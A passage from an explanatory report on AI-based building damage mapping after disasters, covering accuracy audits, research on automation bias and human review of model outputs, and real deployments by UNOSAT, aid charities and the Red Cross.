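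|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | Satellite | 65,000 of 110,000 | 96% | 82% | 31,000 (26,000–37,000) |
| Montego Bay | Satellite | 17,000 of 61,000 | 86% | 71% | 18,000 (15,000–20,000) |
| St. Elizabeth | Aerial | Not given | 76% | 91% | 20,000 (not given) |
| Westmoreland | Aerial | Not given | Not given | Not given | 21,000 (not given) |

The estimates for Black River and Montego Bay cover only buildings larger than 50 square metres.

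The 96% for Black River applies only to buildings the satellite could see, and cloud covered 59% of the building outlines. If damage was as common under the cloud as elsewhere, the map flagged only about 39% of the damaged buildings in the area. HASTE sensibly marks the covered buildings as unknown, but a manager has to remember that some of them may be damaged.

Even for the visible buildings, these figures measure how closely the model's labels match an analyst's, and analysts reading images can miss a lot. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared several damage maps with the Turkish government's survey of buildings on the ground. One map came from the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service, whose staff had read satellite images by eye. Their labels for whether a building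 had collapsed matched the survey 96.1% of the time. This accuracy was high because most buildings were still standing, and the staff missed 50.3% of the buildings that the survey recorded as collapsed.

A model can agree much more closely with these image readers than with the ground survey. Microsoft's damage scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the Copernicus labels and 0.29 with the survey. A separate model that used radar images missed 3.7% of collapsed buildings when checked against the Copernicus labels and 23.0% when checked against the survey. Its developers had used Copernicus labels to train it, which may explain part of its agreement with them.

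The 50.3% is uncertain because the survey is also an imperfect standard. Officials were still revising it, and Voelker and colleagues used a version from two weeks after the earthquakes. An engineer's "collapsed" may also differ from an image reader's "destroyed".

Maps made from overhead images can miss serious damage to the sides of buildings. A British field team graded one building in Antakya as very heavily damaged, one step below destruction, and the team's photograph shows the damage on its sides. Microsoft's map, made from overhead images, put the damage at 0%. Flooding and storm surge can also leave damage that doesn't show from overhead. Radar captures buildings from an angle and could in principle show their sides, but Voelker and colleagues say researchers have yet to work out how best to use this.

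### When two images of the same building disagree

*Now you see it, Now you don't* tested how much human damage labels depend on whether the images come from drones or satellites. It covers 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, 14,268 of them after Ian. The drone labels came from an existing dataset. Annotators labelled the satellite images on the xBD scale, using the same building outlines, and a committee reviewed every label. Neither the annotators nor the committee saw the drone images or labels while doing this work.

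The disagreement rate of 29.02% is the lowest of the audit's four estimates. Many buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and for this estimate the researchers counted a building as a match if any of its satellite labels agreed with the drone label. When they used the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, the disagreement was 32%, and the highest estimate was 36%. Inconsistent labelling of the satellite images can't explain the disagreement with the drone labels, because labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed in only 7.4% of pairs.

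When satellite and drone labels disagreed, the satellite label usually showed less damage. Satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20.43% compared with drone labels. Drone images produced more than twice as many "major damage" labels as satellite images, and buildings with a drone label of "major damage" more often had a satellite label of "minor" or "none" than "major". The number of buildings labeled as destroyed was nearly the same for both.

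Drone images have pixels 2 to 5 centimetres across, compared with 30 to 80 for satellite images, so the drone labels may well be closer to the truth. The audit had no ground inspections to check this against, and it covers only hurricanes. But it shows that a model could reproduce every satellite label and still disagree with the drone labels for at least 29% of these buildings. A gain of a few points on a satellite benchmark may therefore not bring the map any closer to what an inspector would find.

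Damage maps of the same place can also differ depending on when the images were taken. After Cyclone Gezani hit Toamasina in Madagascar in 2026, Robinson and colleagues mapped damage in parts of the city from February images and again from March images. Many buildings classified as damaged in February were classified as undamaged in March. Some of these changes may reflect repair or clean-up, and others may reflect disagreement between the models, but the researchers can't yet separate the two.

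### Which uses the figures support

None of these checks compared a map's ranking of neighbourhoods with a full ground survey, so the evidence for using maps this way is indirect. The closest test is in the Turkish study, where Ramachandran and colleagues divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres and calculated the share of damaged buildings in each. They counted a health facility as probably damaged if its cell was in the worst quarter. With this method, the Microsoft map identified five of the seven damaged facilities instead of three, which raised its sensitivity from 43% to 71%. It also gave four false alarms instead of two, which lowered its specificity from 94% to 87%.

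A facility in a badly hit area may still be intact, so this method is better suited to choosing areas than to judging individual facilities. But the Microsoft and Google maps often differed on which areas were worst. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38, which implies that only about half of the facilities in one map's worst areas were also in the other's.

The Jamaican figures show how ranking districts by damage can go wrong. At the Black River rates, a map would flag about 1,170 buildings for every 1,000 that were damaged, and at the St. Elizabeth rates it would flag about 835. Two districts with identical damage could therefore appear to differ by 40% because the model worked better on one set of images. A manager can reasonably act on a large difference between neighbourhoods, particularly if it comes from destroyed buildings, for which drone and satellite labels give similar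 counts. Small differences aren't a good basis for deciding who gets help first, and areas under cloud need a separate plan.

For single buildings, a flag is more useful than the absence of one. At Rolling Fork, 86% of flagged buildings had serious damage, which is high enough to justify sending an inspector. But the map also missed a fifth of the seriously damaged buildings there, and the miss rate in Turkey could have been much higher. Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that neither map was sensitive enough to replace ground evaluations of health facilities. Andrew Schroeder, a co-author who leads research at the aid organisation Direct Relief, told the organisation that the maps' speed and scale were very impressive, but that people won't trust them in a crisis until developers correct these errors.

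Someone needs to visit the building before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as refusing a claim or demolishing a house. After Hurricane Laura, agencies used drone images instead of inspections, and people's mistakes in labelling those images led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

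## Experiments on whether people catch a model's errors

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people may not notice an automated system's errors, because automation leaves them to monitor work they no longer practise.

### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Once engineers have automated the controls, the operator has to check that they are working and take over when they aren't.

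Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the plant like a beginner, and usually has to step in when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the next operators would not get the practice of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had learned by running them manually.

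Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it an "impossible task" for operators to judge a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

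An analyst checking a damage map has an easier job in one respect, because she can look at a building for as long as she likes. But most of the labels may be right, and she gets less practice at labelling herself. Bainbridge advised making automatic systems fail obviously. HASTE does this for buildings under cloud, which it marks as unknown, but a collapsed house labelled "intact" looks the same on the map as any other house with that label.

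Experiments can test several predictions of this argument. Automation should improve results while it works and leave people worse off when it fails. People should catch fewer errors when the system is usually right, and those with more experience with the task should catch more.

### What happens when automation breaks down

Onnasch and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the criteria for choosing them were reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as air traffic control. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or if it extended to later stages. The researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely they correlated with the degree of automation,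 on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The first two rows support Bainbridge. The evidence on awareness is more mixed. Five experiments found that more automation reduced awareness, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

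Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose an action. In these, the correlation with performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. This supports letting a model label buildings while a manager decides which streets to inspect.

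However, the study-by-study results imply that only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of Onnasch's team ran both. Moreover, an operator knows she must do the work by hand when automation breaks down completely, but a wrong label gives her no such warning. The −0.90 is therefore better evidence that managers who choose the streets will cope if the model stops working than that they will notice its mistakes.

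Jamieson and Skraaning also apply their doubts about complex systems to these experiments, and they prefer to draw design principles from observing complex work. Most of the 18 experiments tested students, but the few that tested experts showed no clear difference.

### Planted errors

Researchers test whether people notice silent errors by planting them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

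*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong | Brain scans rated clear without AI | The same scans rated clear with a false AI finding |
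|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite conflicting evidence or without looking for any. Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced readers of the brain scans ignored the false aneurysms, although each percentage in that study comes from only 30 readings. But even the most experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

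The mammogram figures compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, not radiologists with and without AI. The gap therefore includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

Other evidence suggests that bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline.

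For damage maps, the most relevant errors are those where the model fails to flag damage. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Gaze measurements showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancer. An analyst who has nominally checked a whole damage map may likewise have only glanced at the unflagged buildings.

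Reviewers can do better when they have a record to check the output against. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the patient's data. One described a feature of the heart that the scan report didn't mention. The paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model identified most hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

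Analysts checking a damage map often have no separate record to compare it with. According to the education review, people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues described this "prevalence effect" in visual searches in 2005. Someone who has looked at hundreds of images without finding anything tends to stop searching sooner and needs stronger evidence before reporting a target.

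A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so those that remain may be harder to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, the model missed 570 damaged ones, or 6.3% of the buildings it left unflagged. If its sensitivity rose from 43% to 90%, it would miss 100, or about 1.2% of unflagged buildings. An analyst checking 300 unflagged buildings would then come across three or four damaged ones instead of 19.

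The better model usually still leaves fewer errors on the map. Suppose the analyst checks every unflagged building and overlooks 20% of the damaged ones with the old model but 40% with the new one. She would still overlook fewer damaged buildings, 40 instead of 114. A small improvement is riskier, because if the new model missed 500 buildings instead of 570 and the share she overlooked rose to 25%, she would overlook 125 instead of 114.

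Reader studies can hide this effect because they often include far more targets than people see at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer to study how radiologists respond to high prevalence, with and without AI. In ordinary screening, very few women have cancer. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than they would with an accurate commercial system.

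A model's reliability may also affect how hard people try. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same experiment. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They must have replaced many correct recommendations with wrong ones, so inattention can't fully explain the result. Collins would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

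### Whether a reviewer improves on the model

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make the overall result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Adding AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but adding a person reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

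One research team tested both situations with the same design. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On bird photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. An agency could find out which situation it is in by having analysts and the model separately label the same sample of buildings, then checking both sets of labels against ground inspections.

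The average loss may depend on which studies researchers include. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss of 0.35 in newer experiments with generative AI. That figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results they collected, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

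Both meta-analyses looked at dividing a task so that the person and the AI handle different parts instead of both judging the same case. Only three experiments in the first had a fixed division, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the second, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results than the others. This is encouraging for handing a model one bounded step, but the researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

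### Judging before seeing the output

A person who judges a case before seeing the model's answer can't simply copy it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If they agree, their answer stands.

The researchers compared this procedure with showing people the AI's advice, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. They calculated what the procedure would have produced by combining judgments that people had already made without AI. The procedure was more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

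But it did about 12 percentage points worse than AI advice on cases where the AI was wrong. The cases where a person's first answer disagreed with the AI's show why.

| Cases of disagreement | Final answer right when the person sees the AI's advice | Final answer right when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from its errors but also led them to reject much of its correct advice. The second person sided with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the procedure's gains outweighed its losses. If the average gain when the AI was right and the average loss when it was wrong stayed the same, the procedure would stop being worthwhile if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

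Independent judges therefore improve overall accuracy without necessarily catching more of the model's errors. Berger and colleagues found that people's unaided answers tended to resemble the AI's when the AI was wrong, so two checkers given the same image may make the same mistakes. In every dataset, the procedure found a larger share of the real cases than AI advice did, so it could still help an agency that mainly wants to avoid missing damaged buildings.

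Having people judge every case independently takes a lot of work, however. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, so 10,000 buildings would require at least 12,200 human labels. It would take less work to collect independent judgments only for an audit sample or for the cases that the model defers.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing them the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

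The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. In the datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied, explanations did not make expert dermatologists more accurate than plain advice did. According to the education review, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation, but this may be because they accepted more of its correct answers.

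In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn in which cases the AI is reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions where participants saw the correct answer after each case.

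With explanations but no such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. With both, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range included zero. These results challenge the pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis, but they don't prove that feedback works, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations.

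Feedback is also harder to provide after a disaster than in an experiment. Analysts would need results from random visits to unflagged buildings to learn what they had missed, and those results might come too late to help during the same disaster response.

### Effort, pay and practice

The effort of correcting an error affects whether people report it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they corrected fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

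This makes the design of the checking software important. If an analyst can accept a damage label with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, she will probably change fewer labels. The software could instead let her mark a label as doubtful with one click and fill in the details later.

Participants' attitudes to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate. An agency might therefore benefit from including sceptics among its reviewers. But because the study measured attitudes without changing them, it doesn't show that training people to be sceptical would have the same effect.

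The studies covered here also provide little evidence on training people with examples of failure. None of the 18 experiments pooled by Onnasch and colleagues gave operators that kind of training. Berger, Burton and colleagues examined case-level data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. Learning to follow a good model is a different skill from spotting its occasional mistakes.

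Planted test cases could make errors more common and give reviewers regular practice at catching them. An agency might mislabel buildings it knows are damaged as "intact" in a reviewer's queue and restore the correct labels afterwards. Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that the queue contains tests might reduce this problem. The experiments above didn't measure whether planted cases improve detection.

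Planted cases measure more reliably how well reviewers catch errors. If an analyst catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. This estimate doesn't apply to damage that the image doesn't show, and it might be too high if she checks more carefully because she expects a test.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Because researchers know the right answers in an experiment, they can score it precisely, but they still have to decide what counts as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counted a trainee doctor's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. On its own, that rule also counts mistakes the trainee would have made without AI. To separate those from mistakes caused by the AI, researchers need to compare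 the answers with unaided judgments of the same cases.

Participants in these experiments usually check one case at a time, but an emergency manager may receive only a map or a count for each neighbourhood. Experiments on analysts checking labels therefore provide little evidence about whether managers would notice the same errors later. Managers might do worse because they can't see images of the buildings, or better because they hear from residents and fire crews.

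Short experiments are also a poor test of Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. A reviewer who checks 30 cases in one session has no time to lose skills, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their latest estimates don't cover skill retention. To measure lost skills, researchers have to follow people over months or years of real work, as some have begun to do with endoscopists.

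## Automated damage mapping in real disasters

In the first days after a disaster, the people checking a damage map must decide whether to release it without the right answers that researchers can compare reviewers' judgments with in an experiment. Emergency managers in Florida, the United Nations and several aid organisations have used such maps for very different decisions and with very different checks.

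### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In Florida in 2024, state and local agencies chose where to fly the drones for their own purposes, and the research team ran its model when the images were suitable. Manzini and colleagues list three such flights, one after Hurricane Debby (Category 1) and two after Hurricane Helene (Category 4). After Debby, the model labelled 222 buildings in Suwannee County, mostly with low damage levels. After Helene, it labelled 193 buildings in Lafayette and Taylor counties and found more serious damage. It processed these 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

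The researchers had chosen this model from eight candidates by testing them on 4,092 buildings from four disasters outside the training data. It had the best macro F1 score, Manzini and colleagues report, at 0.554, while random labelling scored 0.175. For each label, F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A model with 50% precision and 62% sensitivity on every label would score 0.554. In a town where 90% of buildings were undamaged, a model that called every building undamaged would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19, because it would score zero on the other four of the five labels.

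With a score of 0.554, many individual buildings could be labelled wrongly. Members of the research team inspected the outputs remotely, and the main problem they found was with the Dekle Beach labels, which they withheld. Those labels came from a reduced-resolution image in which each pixel covered 25.3 centimetres of ground, compared with 1.65 centimetres in the image from the other Helene flight.

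At Dekle Beach, 82.6% of labels changed with the full-resolution image and 39.1% changed with corrected outlines, but these percentages come from a small number of buildings. The researchers had corrected the outlines of 46 buildings, and the percentages are consistent with changes to 38 and 18 of 46 labels. The percentages don't show how many labels were wrong, because the researchers compared runs of the model with each other rather than with the buildings themselves.

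The inspection caught a fault that spoiled a whole batch of labels, but a single wrong label in an otherwise plausible map would have been harder to notice. The total of 415 buildings seems to include those in Dekle Beach. If so, managers received labels for only about 370 buildings.

No specific inspection or delivery of aid is known to have resulted from these labels. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured the system's effect on the response. The labels probably didn't arrive much sooner than a person's reading of the images would have. The researchers typically received a flight's images about a day after hearing that it had finished, because the field teams had poor connections and more urgent work. Once during Helene, someone carried the image to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers couldn't run the model until the drone team had left.

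To remove this delay, the researchers recommend sending a computer into the field with the drone team. But remote inspectors would still need the images to check the labels, so the field team would have to do the checking itself or wait for the inspectors.

### What practitioners asked for

The researchers were surprised that the 91 practitioners they trained asked so little about accuracy. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said "no". The researchers conclude that their field needs new measures of success, because managers care about making decisions sooner and better.

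That seems right, but a manager still needs to know how often the labels are wrong, for example to decide how many unflagged streets to visit.

By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico had trained on the system, now called CLARKE, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). In the same article, Manzini says that CLARKE produces assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. The university is promoting its own invention, and people who trained on it may never use it in a disaster.

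If agencies do use CLARKE, the researchers may not be there to inspect the labels. In their account of the two hurricanes, Manzini and colleagues wrote that manual oversight by their own team was not sustainable, but that human oversight was the only practical safeguard for now. An agency that adopts CLARKE without assigning someone to inspect the labels would be using a system that is checked much less closely than the one in Florida.

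### The UN Satellite Centre

The UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) makes damage maps for humanitarian agencies. Its analysts used to compare images from before and after a disaster by eye. After a large disaster, agencies often couldn't wait for them to cover the whole area. Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for the centre, the UN Secretary-General's office and Google, describe how the centre now uses SKAI, a damage model from Google, for part of this work.

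A separate model first outlines the buildings. An untuned version of SKAI then makes a rough map of where damage is concentrated, which analysts use to decide where to look closely. They label a sample of buildings there, and the team retrains SKAI on those labels. The retrained model then classifies the remaining buildings. An analyst reviews the result and corrects it where necessary before the centre publishes it.

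The project team compared this method with fully manual maps of nine disasters, including the 2023 earthquakes in Syria and a volcanic eruption in Tonga. On average, analysts using the method covered seven times the area and produced "directional findings" in under a day, a sixth of the time manual mapping took. Directional findings show roughly where the damage is, so a corrected map of individual buildings may take longer. Getting usable images can also take several days, especially when clouds cover the area.

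The model reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more only when analysts gave it a large, balanced sample of damaged and undamaged buildings, and the best models needed at least 500 examples of each. A lightly damaged area may not contain 500 damaged buildings, so the method is likely to work least well where damage is rare and hardest to find.

UNOSAT began using the system in real disasters in late 2025. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation lab that leads the project, counts 11 uses in nine countries. The largest use it describes was after Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, where the model gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres.

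Analysts later compared the model's results with manual maps and found similarity scores (r²) between 0.84 and 0.94. Identical maps score 1, and UN Global Pulse considers anything above 0.8 good enough for operational use. But if r² here is the usual squared correlation, two maps can have a high score and very different totals. For example, a model that found exactly half of the damaged buildings in every district would still score 1. The Jamaican scores therefore support using the map to compare districts more than to count damaged buildings. The manual maps were also made from images, not field visits.

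Neither Bromley and colleagues nor UN Global Pulse reports how many labels the analysts corrected, so it's hard to tell how much their final review improves the maps. In the newer version of the software, labelling is optional, and the model can produce a first damage map without it. Skipping the labelling saves time but may change the review, because analysts may see the model's output before they have judged any buildings themselves.

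The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the Jamaican map to estimate the amount and location of debris within days instead of weeks. The estimate was 4.8 million tonnes, or about 480,000 truckloads, and the prime minister referred to the analysis when he briefed parliament. The estimate also helped set the order of clearance, a decision for which district totals matter more than individual buildings. If the model mislabels some houses in a district, crews may still clear the right roads, as long as it doesn't make the same kind of error much more often in one district than in another.

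### Venezuela

After the earthquakes of 24 June 2026, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity whose volunteers make maps for aid work, combined damage estimates from several sources. Its own model, fAIr, covered every area. Microsoft's lab used HASTE to map about 72,000 buildings along the coast. Robinson and colleagues report that HASTE flagged 8,400 of them and marked 3,000 as unknown because of cloud. Researchers at two US universities supplied a third, experimental estimate from radar.

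The charity divided each city into small hexagonal areas and recorded which models had found damage in each one. It then showed areas to volunteers on MapSwipe, an app for checking satellite images. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 volunteers took part in four days. They could mark an area as "damaged" or say they weren't sure. If more than half of the volunteers who saw an area chose "damaged", the charity counted the damage as confirmed. Otherwise, it left the area as "uncertain".

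This procedure could confirm a flag but not remove one, so a falsely flagged area would stay on the map as "uncertain", along with areas where volunteers had disagreed because of haze or shadow.

The volunteers also seem to have seen only areas that a model had already flagged. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas* lists the source that flagged each area for checking as fAIr, Microsoft or both, with no option for areas that neither flagged. The charity doesn't say that it left out unflagged areas, but its data format makes any other explanation unlikely. The 600 volunteers would then have had no chance to find damage that both models had missed. The charity also left out the radar estimate, because volunteers can't confirm a radar signal by looking at an ordinary image, so they would not have been shown damage that only the radar had detected.

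Even among the flagged areas, some received more attention than others. The table uses fAIr's counts and the progress that the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team listed in its 2 July release, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*.

| Area | Buildings | Labelled as damaged | Share | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 13,827 | 9% | In progress |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 3,063 | 13% | In progress |
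| La Guaira | 18,430 | 3,244 | 18% | Done |
| Morón | 12,369 | 982 | 8% | Not listed |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 434 | 8% | In progress |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 519 | 21% | None |

Eight days after the earthquakes, people had finished checking only La Guaira, which has about 8% of the buildings. Naiguatá had the highest share of damage according to the model, and no volunteers had checked it.

In Caracas, the charity warned that much of the damage was inside buildings or in weak ground floors and couldn't be seen from above. It published its map of the city as a "screening aid" for people to review. fAIr labelled almost 14,000 buildings there as damaged, while the radar researchers detected none. The charity advised users everywhere to rely on neighbourhood results and to treat labels for single buildings as advisory.

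The charity notes that several volunteers can make the same mistake, and that votes are hard to use when people disagree. It considers remote checking a useful addition, but one that can't show the full extent of damage until someone combines it with field data.

### A debris estimate that rose by three-quarters

UNDP made its own estimates for Venezuela by combining satellite images and AI damage detection with earthquake and engineering models. On 29 June, five days after the earthquakes, it estimated that they had left 1.2 million tonnes of debris. By mid-July, it had used sharper images and field checks to raise the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes, according to UNDP's *The power of data* (2026).

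At the ten tonnes per truck implied by the Jamaican figures, the revision added 90,000 truckloads to the original 120,000. A government that had hired trucks based on the first estimate would have had far too few. UNDP had warned in every report that engineers needed to confirm its estimates in the field. The government now uses the revised figure to plan debris removal. It is unclear from the revision how much of the underestimate came from damage that the AI missed, because the engineering assumptions could also have been wrong.

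The early results also affected where later checks took place. The government used them to rank municipalities and decide where to send engineering teams. In early July, the government and UNDP flew drones over the areas that the first analysis had ranked as priorities. The drones could correct the estimate for those areas, but a badly damaged neighbourhood that the first analysis had missed would have been less likely to be surveyed by drone unless someone on the ground reported it.

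### Maps that send inspectors

The American Red Cross used a remote damage map to direct volunteers after the Aspen Acres Fire in southern Colorado. Walters, writing for the organisation, reports that before its teams went out, it had assessed 272 properties from images and classified 267 as destroyed. Walters doesn't say whether a model or a person classified them, but the inspectors' work would be much the same either way.

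The teams checked the homes on the map and also looked for homes that smoke or trees had hidden. They focused on finding major and minor damage because the remote assessment had concentrated on destroyed homes. If both the map and the teams missed a home, its owner could still ask for help at an assistance centre, though the Red Cross might need extra verification, which could delay the help.

### Maps that send money

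GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, used a damage map to choose where to offer money after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Manila Bulletin's *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene* (2024) describes the process. A Google team used SKAI to find the worst-hit areas by comparing aerial images from before and after the storms. GiveDirectly combined the results with poverty data and sent a list of areas to Propel, a company whose app helps people manage government benefits. Propel then invited its users in those areas to enrol.

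People didn't have to collect documents to prove they were eligible. According to Fortune (2024), the invitations went out on a Tuesday and GiveDirectly planned to pay nearly 1,000 households $1,000 each that Friday. After the 2017 hurricanes, its staff enrolled people in person, which took a few weeks.

The model's labels for individual houses matter less in this arrangement. In an account of an earlier hurricane, GiveDirectly says it labelled about 500 buildings for SKAI and then combined damage and poverty data by census block group, a US statistical area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. A few wrong labels are unlikely to move a block group on or off the list. The charity also accepts that some money will go to poor households whose homes are intact, and $1,000 is still useful to them.

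A missed area is a more serious problem because families there get no invitation. They may never learn that the programme exists, and they have no application for anyone to reconsider. Poor families who don't use the app have the same problem even if the map is perfect.

GiveDirectly later gave money in places its first round had largely left out. The Family Economic Policy Lab (2025) at Appalachian State University reports that 1,462 households in western North Carolina, mainly in Buncombe County, received $1,000 by December 2024. In June 2025, another 639 households in five rural counties received $2,200 each. The second round shows that an aid programme can later reach areas it didn't choose at first, but not that the damage map had missed those counties, since the charity may have had other reasons for starting in Buncombe.

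### Grants after Typhoon Sinlaku

The label on a single home matters much more when a family's eligibility for a grant, or the size of that grant, depends on it. Super Typhoon Sinlaku hit Saipan and Tinian in the Northern Mariana Islands on 14 April 2026. By the registration deadline of 1 June, the American Red Cross had given more than $1.5 million to nearly 2,400 households there and in Guam, according to Manabat's *Red Cross assistance tops $1.5M for Sinlaku-affected families*. To qualify, a household had to prove its identity and address, and show that its main home was in the disaster area and had suffered major damage or been destroyed.

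FlyGuys (2026), a drone photography company, says in a press release that the Red Cross used damage data produced by AI to issue these grants. Its pilots photographed the islands, and another company, TerraFort, used AI to assess 4,135 homes within ten days of the storm. The AI classified 991 as destroyed and 2,267 as having major damage.

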